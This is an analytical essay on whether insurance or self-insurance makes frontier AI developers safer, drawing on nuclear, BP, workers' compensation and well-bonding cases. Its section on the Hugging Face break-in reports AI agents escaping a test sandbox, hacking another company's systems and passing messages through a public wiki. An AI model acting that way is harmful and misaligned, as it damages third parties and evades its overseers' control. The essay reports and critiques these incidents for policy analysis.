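Trout notes that cyber insurers now agree on some defences that customers must have to get cover, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers also rely less on questionnaires because of continuous scanning, which is helped by information from the cloud companies that host customers' systems.

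These conditions are probably the best answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, because they work even when every customer pays the same rate. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study to show how poorly companies protect AI systems, but the study also gives this answer some support. It found that 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. An insurer could require such controls without a sophisticated model of the risk. However, these figures don't show how many companies without a breach also lacked controls, so they can't be used to estimate how much the controls would help.

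Insurers would find it harder to choose conditions for the companies that build the most advanced models. Many of these companies already use basic security measures, and the precautions most likely to prevent a disaster may be new, expensive or specific to one model. An insurer could require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but it would have to decide which tests were good enough and what result should stop the release. Those judgments require much of the knowledge an insurer would need to set an accurate premium.

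Insurers may learn to judge and price AI developers' safety over time. Wolff reports in *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) that cyber insurers' recommendations improved as incidents and data accumulated. Wolff expects past data to be a weak guide to the most important AI risks, but thinks disclosure rules could let insurers price a wider range of risks. Trout agrees about disclosure, saying that breach notification laws made it harder for cyber insurers and their customers to hide bad practices, which led them to put more effort into preventing harm.

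### Pricing what an insurer can observe

Weil thinks insurers can set premiums for AI developers without waiting for accidents. They could use the computing power used to train a model, the results of its capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer makes it available. He points out that insurers covered satellites before they had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down.

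Most of these measures reflect how dangerous a developer's activities are more than how careful it is. Of Weil's measures, only the safety evaluations would distinguish a developer with good safeguards from an equally ambitious one without them. Training compute would still be a better basis for a premium than revenue, because it would count a powerful model that the developer had not yet sold.

If an insurer is still unsure about a developer after looking at this evidence, Weil expects it to charge more. He calls the extra charge a tax on opacity, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to assess. Prices that insurers have mentioned to Trout suggest that the charge could be large. For a compulsory policy covering catastrophic AI risks, with a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars, insurers might want roughly 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with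 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. On a $300 million policy, moving from the top of the AI range to the bottom would save a developer $12 million a year.

A developer could get some of that saving by becoming easier to assess without becoming safer. But disclosure is more attractive to a careful developer, because a careless one's records might give the insurer reason to charge it more. Once careful developers have disclosed their records, an insurer can reasonably suspect that those that refuse are careless. This works only if the insurer can understand the records, which again depends on the quality of its tests.

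### Why nuclear insurers inspect and directors' insurers do not

Insurers in other industries differ greatly in how closely they examine their customers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that regulates reactors. ANI employs its own engineers, along with specialists in nuclear operations and radiation protection. Its engineering department inspects reactors and reviews operating incidents and planned changes to plants, according to ANI's *Engineering*. The engineers also assess new technologies, which one of them discusses in an interview with the insurance broker WTW, *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026).

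*Engineering for Safety*, from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), says that site inspections inform its underwriting and rating, and that its engineers recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. Trout explains that the inspections produce an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The correlation is good evidence that ANI can tell safer plants from riskier ones, but weaker evidence that it could do so alone, because its engineers keep in contact with both the Commission and the Institute.

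Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of this success may be luck, since insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, which would make their premiums imply a higher risk than they actually expected.

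Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs and damages when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers, by contrast, often fail to take measures that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing, as Trout reports. Large potential claims and business customers, both present here, are therefore not enough to make an insurer monitor closely.

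Competition probably explains part of the difference. A company that dislikes its directors' insurer can look for a less demanding one, and the executives whose conduct the policy covers have some influence over the choice. A nuclear plant operator can't buy liability cover from a rival of ANI. Trout also stresses that ANI specializes. It covers only the nuclear industry, so it can justify a permanent staff of engineers.

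The risks also differ. An engineer can inspect a pump or review how a plant handled an incident, whereas executives planning a fraud will try to hide it. American law also makes it fairly clear who pays for a nuclear accident. When liability instead depends on what people knew or intended, an insurer may save more by hiring good lawyers than by preventing harm.

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways: they are few, each could cause a very large loss, and an insurer could test their models directly. But insurers might compete for their business by asking fewer questions, and the United States has no AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose findings an insurer could use to check its own. AI models also change far faster than reactors, so an inspection may be out of date within months.

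### What insurers were testing in 2026

Some insurers already test AI systems. CSIS reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. For example, Munich Re has insured an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such guarantees can work in narrow fields where companies have used AI for some time. An error rate on mortgage applications is much easier to measure than the chance that a general-purpose model will help someone build a weapon.

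Other insurers mainly ask customers questions. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. These questions resemble the questionnaires that Schwarcz and Wolff criticize in cyber insurance. A company may report that it has a written policy on testing its models but not follow it.

CSIS reports no AI insurance premium that demonstrably fell when a customer became safer. AI safety seems to have had no effect on the price of ordinary general liability insurance. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that covered the risk without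 mentioning or pricing it.

Insurers can face large unexpected losses when they cover a risk without pricing it. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes from this and other cases that insurers usually price catastrophes fairly well once they know they are covering them, even with little data. To price AI catastrophes this way, insurers would have to cover them deliberately, but most have so far preferred to exclude AI or leave it unmentioned in their policies.

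In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, used nine standard criteria to assess whether insurers could cover generative AI. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of them outright. Two were the maximum possible loss and the gap between what customers and insurers know. CSIS gives the third as average loss size in one place and loss frequency in another.

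The assessment mostly concerns companies that use AI, and both failures look different for a developer. Insurers worry that a fault in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. An insurer covering only the developer can limit its loss by capping the policy, although a low cap leaves most of the harm uninsured. Insurers also often can't see which models their customers use or for what, but a developer controls its own model and could let an insurer examine it. An addition to the insurer AXA XL's cyber policies fits this reasoning. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

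In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the best score too highly on public tests for the results to be informative. CSIS quotes Gallagher Re's warning that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Restricted access is a serious problem for an insurer covering the possible victims of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, because that insurer has no right to test it. An insurer covering Anthropic could demand access before selling a policy, but it would still need experts to design better tests than the public ones.

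Almost none of the cover that CSIS describes is for frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures ElevenLabs, which builds its own voice models, but the insurer's policies pay at most $50 million per customer. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is the clearest case of insurers taking on a frontier developer's AI risks. It is not clear from press reports whether the insurers tested any of OpenAI's models or how they set the price.

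## Whether losses paid by the company reach the people who make its decisions

A developer might take too little care even if it could pay for any accident and understood its systems better than any insurer. Its losses fall on shareholders, while executives and team leaders set the safety budget and choose the release dates. Self-insurance makes those people careful only if the company's losses hurt them too, or if they care about the shareholders' money as much as their own.

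### Short careers and rare accidents

Trout cites a large body of sociological research which finds that managers often resist safety spending that cuts into profits. They are sometimes right to resist, since some precautions cost more than they are worth. Trout also quotes the sociologist John Downer, who says it is hard to hold anyone accountable for failing to prevent a very rare accident, because managers usually hold a post for only a few years and investors watch each quarter's earnings.

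In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution halves a 1% yearly risk of a $10 billion loss. Suppose the manager who decides on it receives a bonus of 0.1% of the company's yearly profit. Skipping the precaution adds $30,000 a year to the bonus. If the accident happens, the manager loses the job and $5 million in future pay, but pays none of the $10 billion. Halving the risk is worth $25,000 a year to the manager, so the manager rejects a precaution that would save the company $20 million a year on average, after its cost. If there is an even chance that the manager will have left before the accident, the precaution is worth only $12,500 a year to the manager.

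Stock options, which technology companies often give their staff, only partly expose decision-makers to the company's losses. An employee with the right to buy shares at $100 gains if the price rises to $150, but is no worse off at $20 than at $90. Employees who hold options therefore get a full share of the gains from a fast launch but bear only a limited share of the losses from a disaster.

Insurers have a similar problem. Trout notes that an underwriter under pressure to sell policies this year may leave a successor to deal with the claims, although he thinks insurance regulation limits this fairly well.

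### Optimism about one's own risks

Even an owner who bears the whole loss will act to prevent it only if they believe it could happen. Trout describes research in behavioural economics which finds that people sometimes round very small probabilities down to zero, and judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall examples. An executive who treats a disaster as impossible will not spend more to prevent it just because the company would have to pay for it, however large the loss.

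Most of these studies are about consumers, but Trout also cites research that found the same biases among managers. He adds that older companies tend to handle rare risks better if their industry has already had a catastrophe. AI developers have had little time to learn from one, and venture capital encourages their founders to take big risks for big rewards.

Some leaders of AI developers talk constantly about disaster, so it seems odd to accuse the developers of ignoring it. Trout cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. In *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, Forlini (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving too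 fast.

But people can judge the average risk correctly and still be too optimistic about themselves. A founder may think that AI is very dangerous in general and that the safest outcome is for their own company to build it first.

Competition can also lead the most optimistic developer to release first, a problem Trout compares to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. For example, five developers might estimate a release's risk of disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5% when the true risk is 2%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer that estimates 0.5% is likely to release first, and it gives its own potential loss only a quarter of the proper weight.

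### Competition that rewards speed

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work, such as making chatbots more accurate, but Trout argues that work on rare catastrophes wins a developer little business. As evidence that developers neglect this work, he points to press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority, though this reflects their opinion of what the field should do rather than what any company spends.

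Investors' expectations make delay expensive. When Trout collected his figures in 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, so most of its value depended on future growth. A delay that reduced this value by 0.1% would cost the owners $300 million, three times the yearly expected cost of the $10 billion accident in the example. Much of the benefit of being first also comes at the expense of rivals, so speed can be worth far more to a developer than to society.

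Trout's intuition is that having to hold $20 billion in cash would hardly change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaves. He has no evidence of how either man would respond, and even if he is right, that would be weak evidence that they don't care about their companies' losses. OpenAI's owners already had up to $300 billion to lose, so holding $20 billion in cash would have made it easier for victims to collect but hardly changed what an accident would cost the owners. Even a leader who cared only about money might have carried on as before. A better test would be whether leaders slow down when the expected loss itself rises.

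### How a company's losses can reach its leaders

Founders often own a large part of their company. A founder with a 10% stake would bear $3 million of the precaution's yearly cost and receive $5 million of the yearly saving, and so would want the company to take the precaution. Boards can also give salaried managers more to lose by holding back part of their pay for several years and cancelling it after an accident, or by charging each team every year for the risk it creates. The table applies these methods to the manager in the example.

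| Decision-maker | Yearly cost of the precaution to that person | Yearly benefit to that person | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with $5 million of future pay at risk | $30,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Same manager, with another $2 million of deferred pay at risk | $30,000 | $35,000 | Yes |
| Same manager, if the company charges the team for its expected losses | $30,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| Founder with a 10% stake | $3 million | $5 million | Yes |

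In the third row, the bonus depends on the team's profit after the charge. The precaution lowers the charge by $50 million, which adds $50,000 to the bonus on top of the $25,000 benefit from a safer job. But someone inside the company has to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk. If that person is as optimistic as the manager, the charge will be too low and will hardly fall when the team takes more care.

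Founders' stakes vary too. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so he would not have lost money on shares of his own if its value had fallen then. A founder with billions of dollars may also care more about winning than about losing some of that money.

The best reply to the worry that decision-makers may leave before losses arrive is that some consequences of an accident come long before a court awards damages. A listed company's share price can fall the same day, and lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity can begin within weeks.

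Some lawsuits also target executives. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state's Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable and blames the alleged harms on a quest to win the AI arms race. If Florida wins, Altman could lose his own money unless OpenAI or a directors' insurer pays for him.

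### BP kept its largest risks and had two disasters

The oil company BP is an example of a rich and technically expert company that carried its own risk. Large companies usually pay small losses themselves and insure big ones, but BP did the opposite, as the economists Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith explained in a 1993 article. It let local managers insure losses below about $10 million and generally stopped insuring larger ones.

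During the 1980s, BP paid about $115 million a year in premiums and recovered about $25 million a year in claims. This is weak evidence that insurers overcharged, because a company can easily go ten years without a very large loss. BP had better reasons to self-insure its largest risks. Few insurers would cover a major refinery or an oil platform, BP thought its own engineers understood such risks better, and it was large enough to absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars. For routine risks such as vehicle accidents, many insurers competed to provide cover and handled claims efficiently. Self-insurance should work best under these conditions, although Doherty and Smith were mainly explaining why the strategy made financial sense for shareholders.

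In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, blamed failings at all levels of the company. It found that cost-cutting and pressure to maintain production had weakened safety. It also found that BP had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. A separate panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a low rate of personal injuries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. BP set aside more than $2 billion for claims and paid a $50 million criminal fine.

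Five years later, a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate traced most of the mistakes to a failure of management. It found that many decisions that increased the risk had saved BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, significant time and money, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

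The Deepwater Horizon oil spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion before tax. Its shares lost about half their value within ten weeks. The company sold assets and suspended its dividend, but it survived and paid. Shareholders bore most of the loss. Tony Hayward, the chief executive, lost his job within six months but left with a year's salary and his pension.

BP's record is strong evidence that a company able to pay for its own accidents may still not be careful enough. Paying for the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which involved similar management failings, although a different part of the company ran the well.

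But one case can't show that BP would have been safer with insurance. The commission also blamed Transocean, which had outside liability insurance. Insurers in the early 1990s could offer BP only about $500 million of cover for a single loss, so they would have had little at stake compared with the spill's eventual cost of $65 billion. BP's managers also had no reason to expect a bill that large. Federal law capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, on top of the cost of the clean-up, unless the company had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. BP did not agree to forgo the cap until after the spill.

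The loss did change how BP paid its staff. Hayward's successor, Bob Dudley, made safety the only basis for bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. A board can therefore make managers feel a company's losses, but BP took this step only after its second disaster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

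OpenAI had a financial reason to be careful, because its insurance reportedly covered at most $300 million and it would have had to pay for most of a multibillion-dollar accident itself. Yet it did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's exposure to large losses was evidently not enough to make it watch these tests closely, though it may still have been more careful than it would have been with full insurance.

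California sued OpenAI in November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is close to Trout's account of the race between developers, but no court has tested it yet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

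California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of a million people OpenAI had misled, they would total $5 billion.

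California law forbids insurers to cover fines or restitution in a suit like this one, so OpenAI would have to pay them itself. But the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholders for parties the state has not yet identified. The state has not named any executive, so a fine would affect the people who approved the tests only through its effect on the company.

A court order might affect a developer's managers more directly than a payment by the company, because it could change how they are allowed to run tests. Weil thinks courts should also award punitive damages based on the catastrophe that a developer's practices nearly caused. For instance, if an incident had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the developer might pay $100 million even if the actual damage was small. The developer would then be more likely to pay while the managers responsible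 were still in their jobs.

### Whether OpenAI changed its conduct

After the break-in, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, Xinhua reports. It also paused some model work and delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios. Delaying a major release can cause OpenAI to lose ground to competitors, so the delay is better evidence of a change than a promise to improve.

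The delay was still in force on August 26, but Forlini's account shows that OpenAI had announced Astra's launch by September 4. It is not publicly clear how long the delay lasted or what OpenAI had to fix before going ahead.

It is also unclear why OpenAI made these changes. The company may have worried about paying for a larger accident itself, but it also faced bad publicity, angry officials and a technical failure that could happen again. Attorneys general from several states pressed it for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An insured developer would have faced most of the same pressures. California's suit cannot have caused the first changes, because the state did not announce its investigation until September, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble sooner.

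Some of OpenAI's later conduct fits the worry that a developer will try to limit both the harm it causes and what outsiders learn. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed it had known about, but not reported, another incident, in which its agents exchanged messages through a German wiki page. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents in which it lost control of agents. But OpenAI also published a detailed technical account of the Hugging Face attack and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse a week of the events leading up to it.

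Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures in the following weeks, in which their models had hacked real systems during testing. Meta is rich enough to pay for a very large accident, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still start-ups with limited insurance. This suggests that how a developer funds its losses mattered less than pressures or technical problems that all three shared, although three companies are too few to be sure.

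None of these accounts shows whether anyone at OpenAI considered its uninsured losses when deciding how to run the tests, whether the incident affected any executive's pay, or whether an insurer paid for any of the damage. California's lawsuit could provide better evidence, because the state can demand internal documents and question under oath the people who approved the tests.

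## What happened in other industries when firms carried their own risk or had to buy cover

Nobody has compared AI developers that insure themselves with developers that buy full cover, because there are few of either. Economists have made similar comparisons in industries where thousands of firms have accidents every year. Their results help show whether the discipline insurers impose tends to outweigh moral hazard, or whether insurance has what Trout calls a "net hazard effect" and makes firms less careful.

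### Employers that pay for their own workers' injuries

In the United States, workers' compensation pays people hurt at work, regardless of who was at fault. Most employers buy insurance for these claims, but large ones can often pay them directly. *Workers' Compensation* (Hunt and Dillender, 2017) explains that an insured firm's premium depends on the average risk of its workers' occupations and, through "experience rating", on its own record of claims, which counts for more in larger firms. A small firm's premium therefore changes little with its own claims, while a self-insured firm pays its claims in full.

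If paying their own claims makes employers more careful, states where self-insurance is common should have fewer accidents. Asfaw and Pana-Cryan (2010), in *The Impact of Self-insuring for Workers' Compensation on Worker Fatality Rates*, tested this using workplace deaths in almost every US state between 1999 and 2005. They measured self-insurance by the share of each state's workers' compensation benefits that self-insured firms paid. A 10-percentage-point higher share was associated with a 4.5% lower death rate, after they adjusted for differences in firm size, industry and workforce.

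In a 2009 paper, Asfaw and Pana-Cryan found lower rates of non-fatal injury in states with more self-insurance. But employers can also save money by discouraging claims, so a lower reported rate may not mean fewer injuries. Asfaw and Pana-Cryan later studied deaths because employers can't easily hide them.

The comparison is between states, so it can't show that the self-insured firms themselves had fewer deaths. The same model also implies that states which barred private insurers from the system had about two and a half times the death rate of other states. An effect that large probably has more to do with the kind of work people do in those states than with who insures them. Similar differences between states could explain some or all of the 4.5%.

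Firms also choose whether to self-insure, and they have to qualify. In California, industries with higher injury rates tend to have a larger share of their workers at self-insured firms, with a correlation as high as 0.60, according to Insurance Journal (2017). That would make self-insured firms look more dangerous than they are. But economic historian Fishback notes that most states let firms self-insure only if they passed financial tests. Firms that pass are likely to be large and able to afford safety staff, which would make self-insurance look better than it is.

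*Permanent Disability at Private, Self-Insured Firms* (Reville, Polich and colleagues, 2001) found that injured workers at self-insured firms lost a smaller proportion of their earnings than those at insured firms and had more success in returning to work. The gap in earnings losses shrank once the researchers allowed for pay, industry and firm size, so part of the gap came from differences between the firms rather than from self-insurance itself. The study looked at what happened after an injury, not at how many injuries firms prevented.

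### Safer workplaces or fewer claims

Changes in experience rating provide better evidence, because a government changes the rules for many employers at once. Hunt and Dillender review several studies of such changes. Deaths fell when Ontario introduced experience rating in construction and forestry. American manufacturers show a similar pattern. When states raised workers' benefits by 10%, reported injuries rose by 3.8% to 7.7% at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, but by only 1.8% at those with more than 500. Employers at the larger workplaces usually pay more of the extra cost.

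Some of the improvement came from changes in how injuries were reported and classified, not from safer work. After British Columbia introduced experience rating, short-term claims fell but long-term disability claims rose. Most of the cost of a long-term claim came too late to affect the employer's premium, so firms may have saved money by moving badly injured workers onto long-term claims. When Ontario strengthened experience rating in 2004, reported injuries fell most where employers could easily dispute the claim.

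High deductibles had mixed effects too. At Texas firms that adopted them, the number of large claims fell immediately, while other claims fell only later. The researchers took this as a sign that firms can get tougher on claims quickly but need time to become safer. Hunt and Dillender conclude that making employers pay for their own claims appears to improve safety, but also gives them more reason to stop injured workers from claiming.

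An AI developer may be able to hide harm more easily than an employer can, because an injured worker at least knows about the injury and where it happened.

Lower costs are especially weak evidence of safety when a firm can change what it pays. Texas lets employers leave workers' compensation. Morantz (2016), in *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, studied 15 large companies that did so and found that their costs per hour worked fell by about 44%. But these companies had also replaced the state's benefits with their own plans, so the saving does not show that fewer workers were injured.

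There is some evidence that insurers also improve workplace safety. Hunt and Dillender describe a study of states that stopped requiring insurers to get their prices approved in advance. Premiums and reported injuries both fell, which the researchers attributed to prices that followed each firm's risk more closely.

The evidence on inspections is less encouraging. *The Impact of a State-Based Workers’ Compensation Insurer’s Risk Control Services*, by Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, compared 4,606 employers that received safety visits from a state insurer with similar employers that did not. Total claims rose slightly after the visits, although claims for time off work held steady or fell. The visits may have encouraged workers to report minor injuries, or employers may have asked for visits when they already expected trouble.

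### When Michigan's petrol stations had to buy insurance

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US government required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, usually by having at least $1 million of cover. Many station owners complained that private insurance was scarce or expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover them. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and fuel taxes paid most of the funds' remaining costs.

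By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened in the two states afterwards.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 1997 one insurer quoted $825 a year for a new three-tank system made of reinforced fibreglass and $3,800 for a bare steel system from 1975. Another refused to insure the old system at all. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Using one insurer's later prices, Yin and colleagues calculated that it would save its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

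| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

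Insurance still seems to have helped, but by less, if one compares the percentage declines in the two states. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more to gain from replacing old tanks. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, which is 0.94 above the actual figure. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks and lowered Michigan's rate by roughly 14% of its original level.

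Yin and colleagues considered two other explanations. Michigan's owners might have closed more stations, but the proportion of facilities in use fell by almost the same amount in both states. Insured owners might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors look for leaks, buyers usually test a site before buying it, and the penalty for not reporting a leak is $11,000 a day. Other causes are harder to rule out because only one state made the switch, so anything else that improved Michigan's tanks after 1995 would look like an effect of insurance.

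The study also doesn't test self-insurance, because owners covered by a state fund did not pay for their own leaks. They also paid almost nothing for their cover. This was close to case (b) in the earlier example, full insurance at a flat premium, except that taxpayers paid most of the premium. Michigan's experience shows that insurers who price risk can do better than a fund that does not, but it doesn't show whether a large oil company that paid for its own leaks would have become more careful by buying insurance.

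The result matters more for a start-up that could not pay for the harm it might cause, because its victims would bear the unpaid losses and so in effect insure it for free, much as Michigan's taxpayers did for station owners.

### When Texas oil drillers had to post a bond

Oil and gas companies are supposed to seal their wells when production ends. If a company goes bankrupt first, the state may have to do it. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to provide a financial guarantee, usually called a bond. Outside firms that guarantee an operator's obligations can lose money if the operator fails, so they have a reason to check the operator first. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), these firms base their prices on the operator's ability to pay and its history of safe operation.

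Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much bankruptcy had protected drillers from the cost of their mistakes. Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so a company couldn't choose a later date to avoid the rule. This let Boomhower compare the output of companies that already had bonds with the output of companies that hadn't yet renewed.

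Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Small companies that stayed produced less, and some sold their wells just before the deadline. Most of the lost production went to larger companies with better environmental records.

Environmental results improved. Departing companies abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% across the industry and by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms, with no meaningful change among large firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 66% per active drilling rig.

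The fall in blowouts is the least certain of these findings. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the figure covers the whole state. Compared with Louisiana, blowouts fell by an estimated 51%, but the margin of error ran from about 5% to more than 90%. Blowouts and violations also began to fall in June 2001, when the law passed, many months before most companies needed bonds. Drillers may have improved their records early to get cheaper bonds, but something else could have changed in Texas at the same time.

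The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. They covered only one-sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells (abandoned wells without a known or solvent owner), 37% more than a year earlier. A guarantee can push the worst operators out of an industry and still be far too small to pay for the clean-up the others leave.

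Boomhower's study strongly supports the view that stresses limited liability, because the companies with the most to gain from bankruptcy changed most when an outsider had to guarantee their obligations. It is weaker evidence that the outsider made any given company safer, since much of the improvement came from worse operators leaving, though that distinction may not matter much to people living near a well.

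### How risk moves to companies that can't pay for it

A rich company can avoid a liability by passing the dangerous work to a poorer one. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that this happens with ageing oil and gas wells. Companies often sell wells that earn little, and these wells are especially likely to go to buyers with lower revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a well that earns little can be worth more to a company that expects never to pay for sealing it.

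Sellers choose which wells to sell, and they may choose wells that any owner would have been slow to seal. But if the buyers were simply better at running old wells, we might expect the wells to produce more under their ownership.

In a 1990 article, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability for hazards such as workers' exposure to carcinogens increased the number of small corporations across American industry by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. However, they inferred the motive from the industries in which small companies appeared, and large companies have other reasons to contract work out to small ones.

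Texas drillers and small chemical firms are very different from Google. The American coal industry is a closer match, because some of its largest companies were allowed to guarantee their own obligations. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. They could buy the guarantee from a third party or, in states that permitted it, use "self-bonding," which meant passing a financial test and promising to cover the cost themselves.

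Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, which all used self-bonds, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. A coal company could pass the test while prices were high, but its promise was most likely to fail when prices collapsed, which hit the whole industry at once. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

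The public did not have to pay the whole cost. Peabody and Arch, for example, replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees as they came out of bankruptcy. Nobody showed that self-bonded mines did more damage than others, so the episode is little evidence of how self-bonding affects the care companies take. But it does show that regulators can't treat a company's present wealth as a guarantee against a cost that falls due many years later.

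### When insurance made accidents more likely

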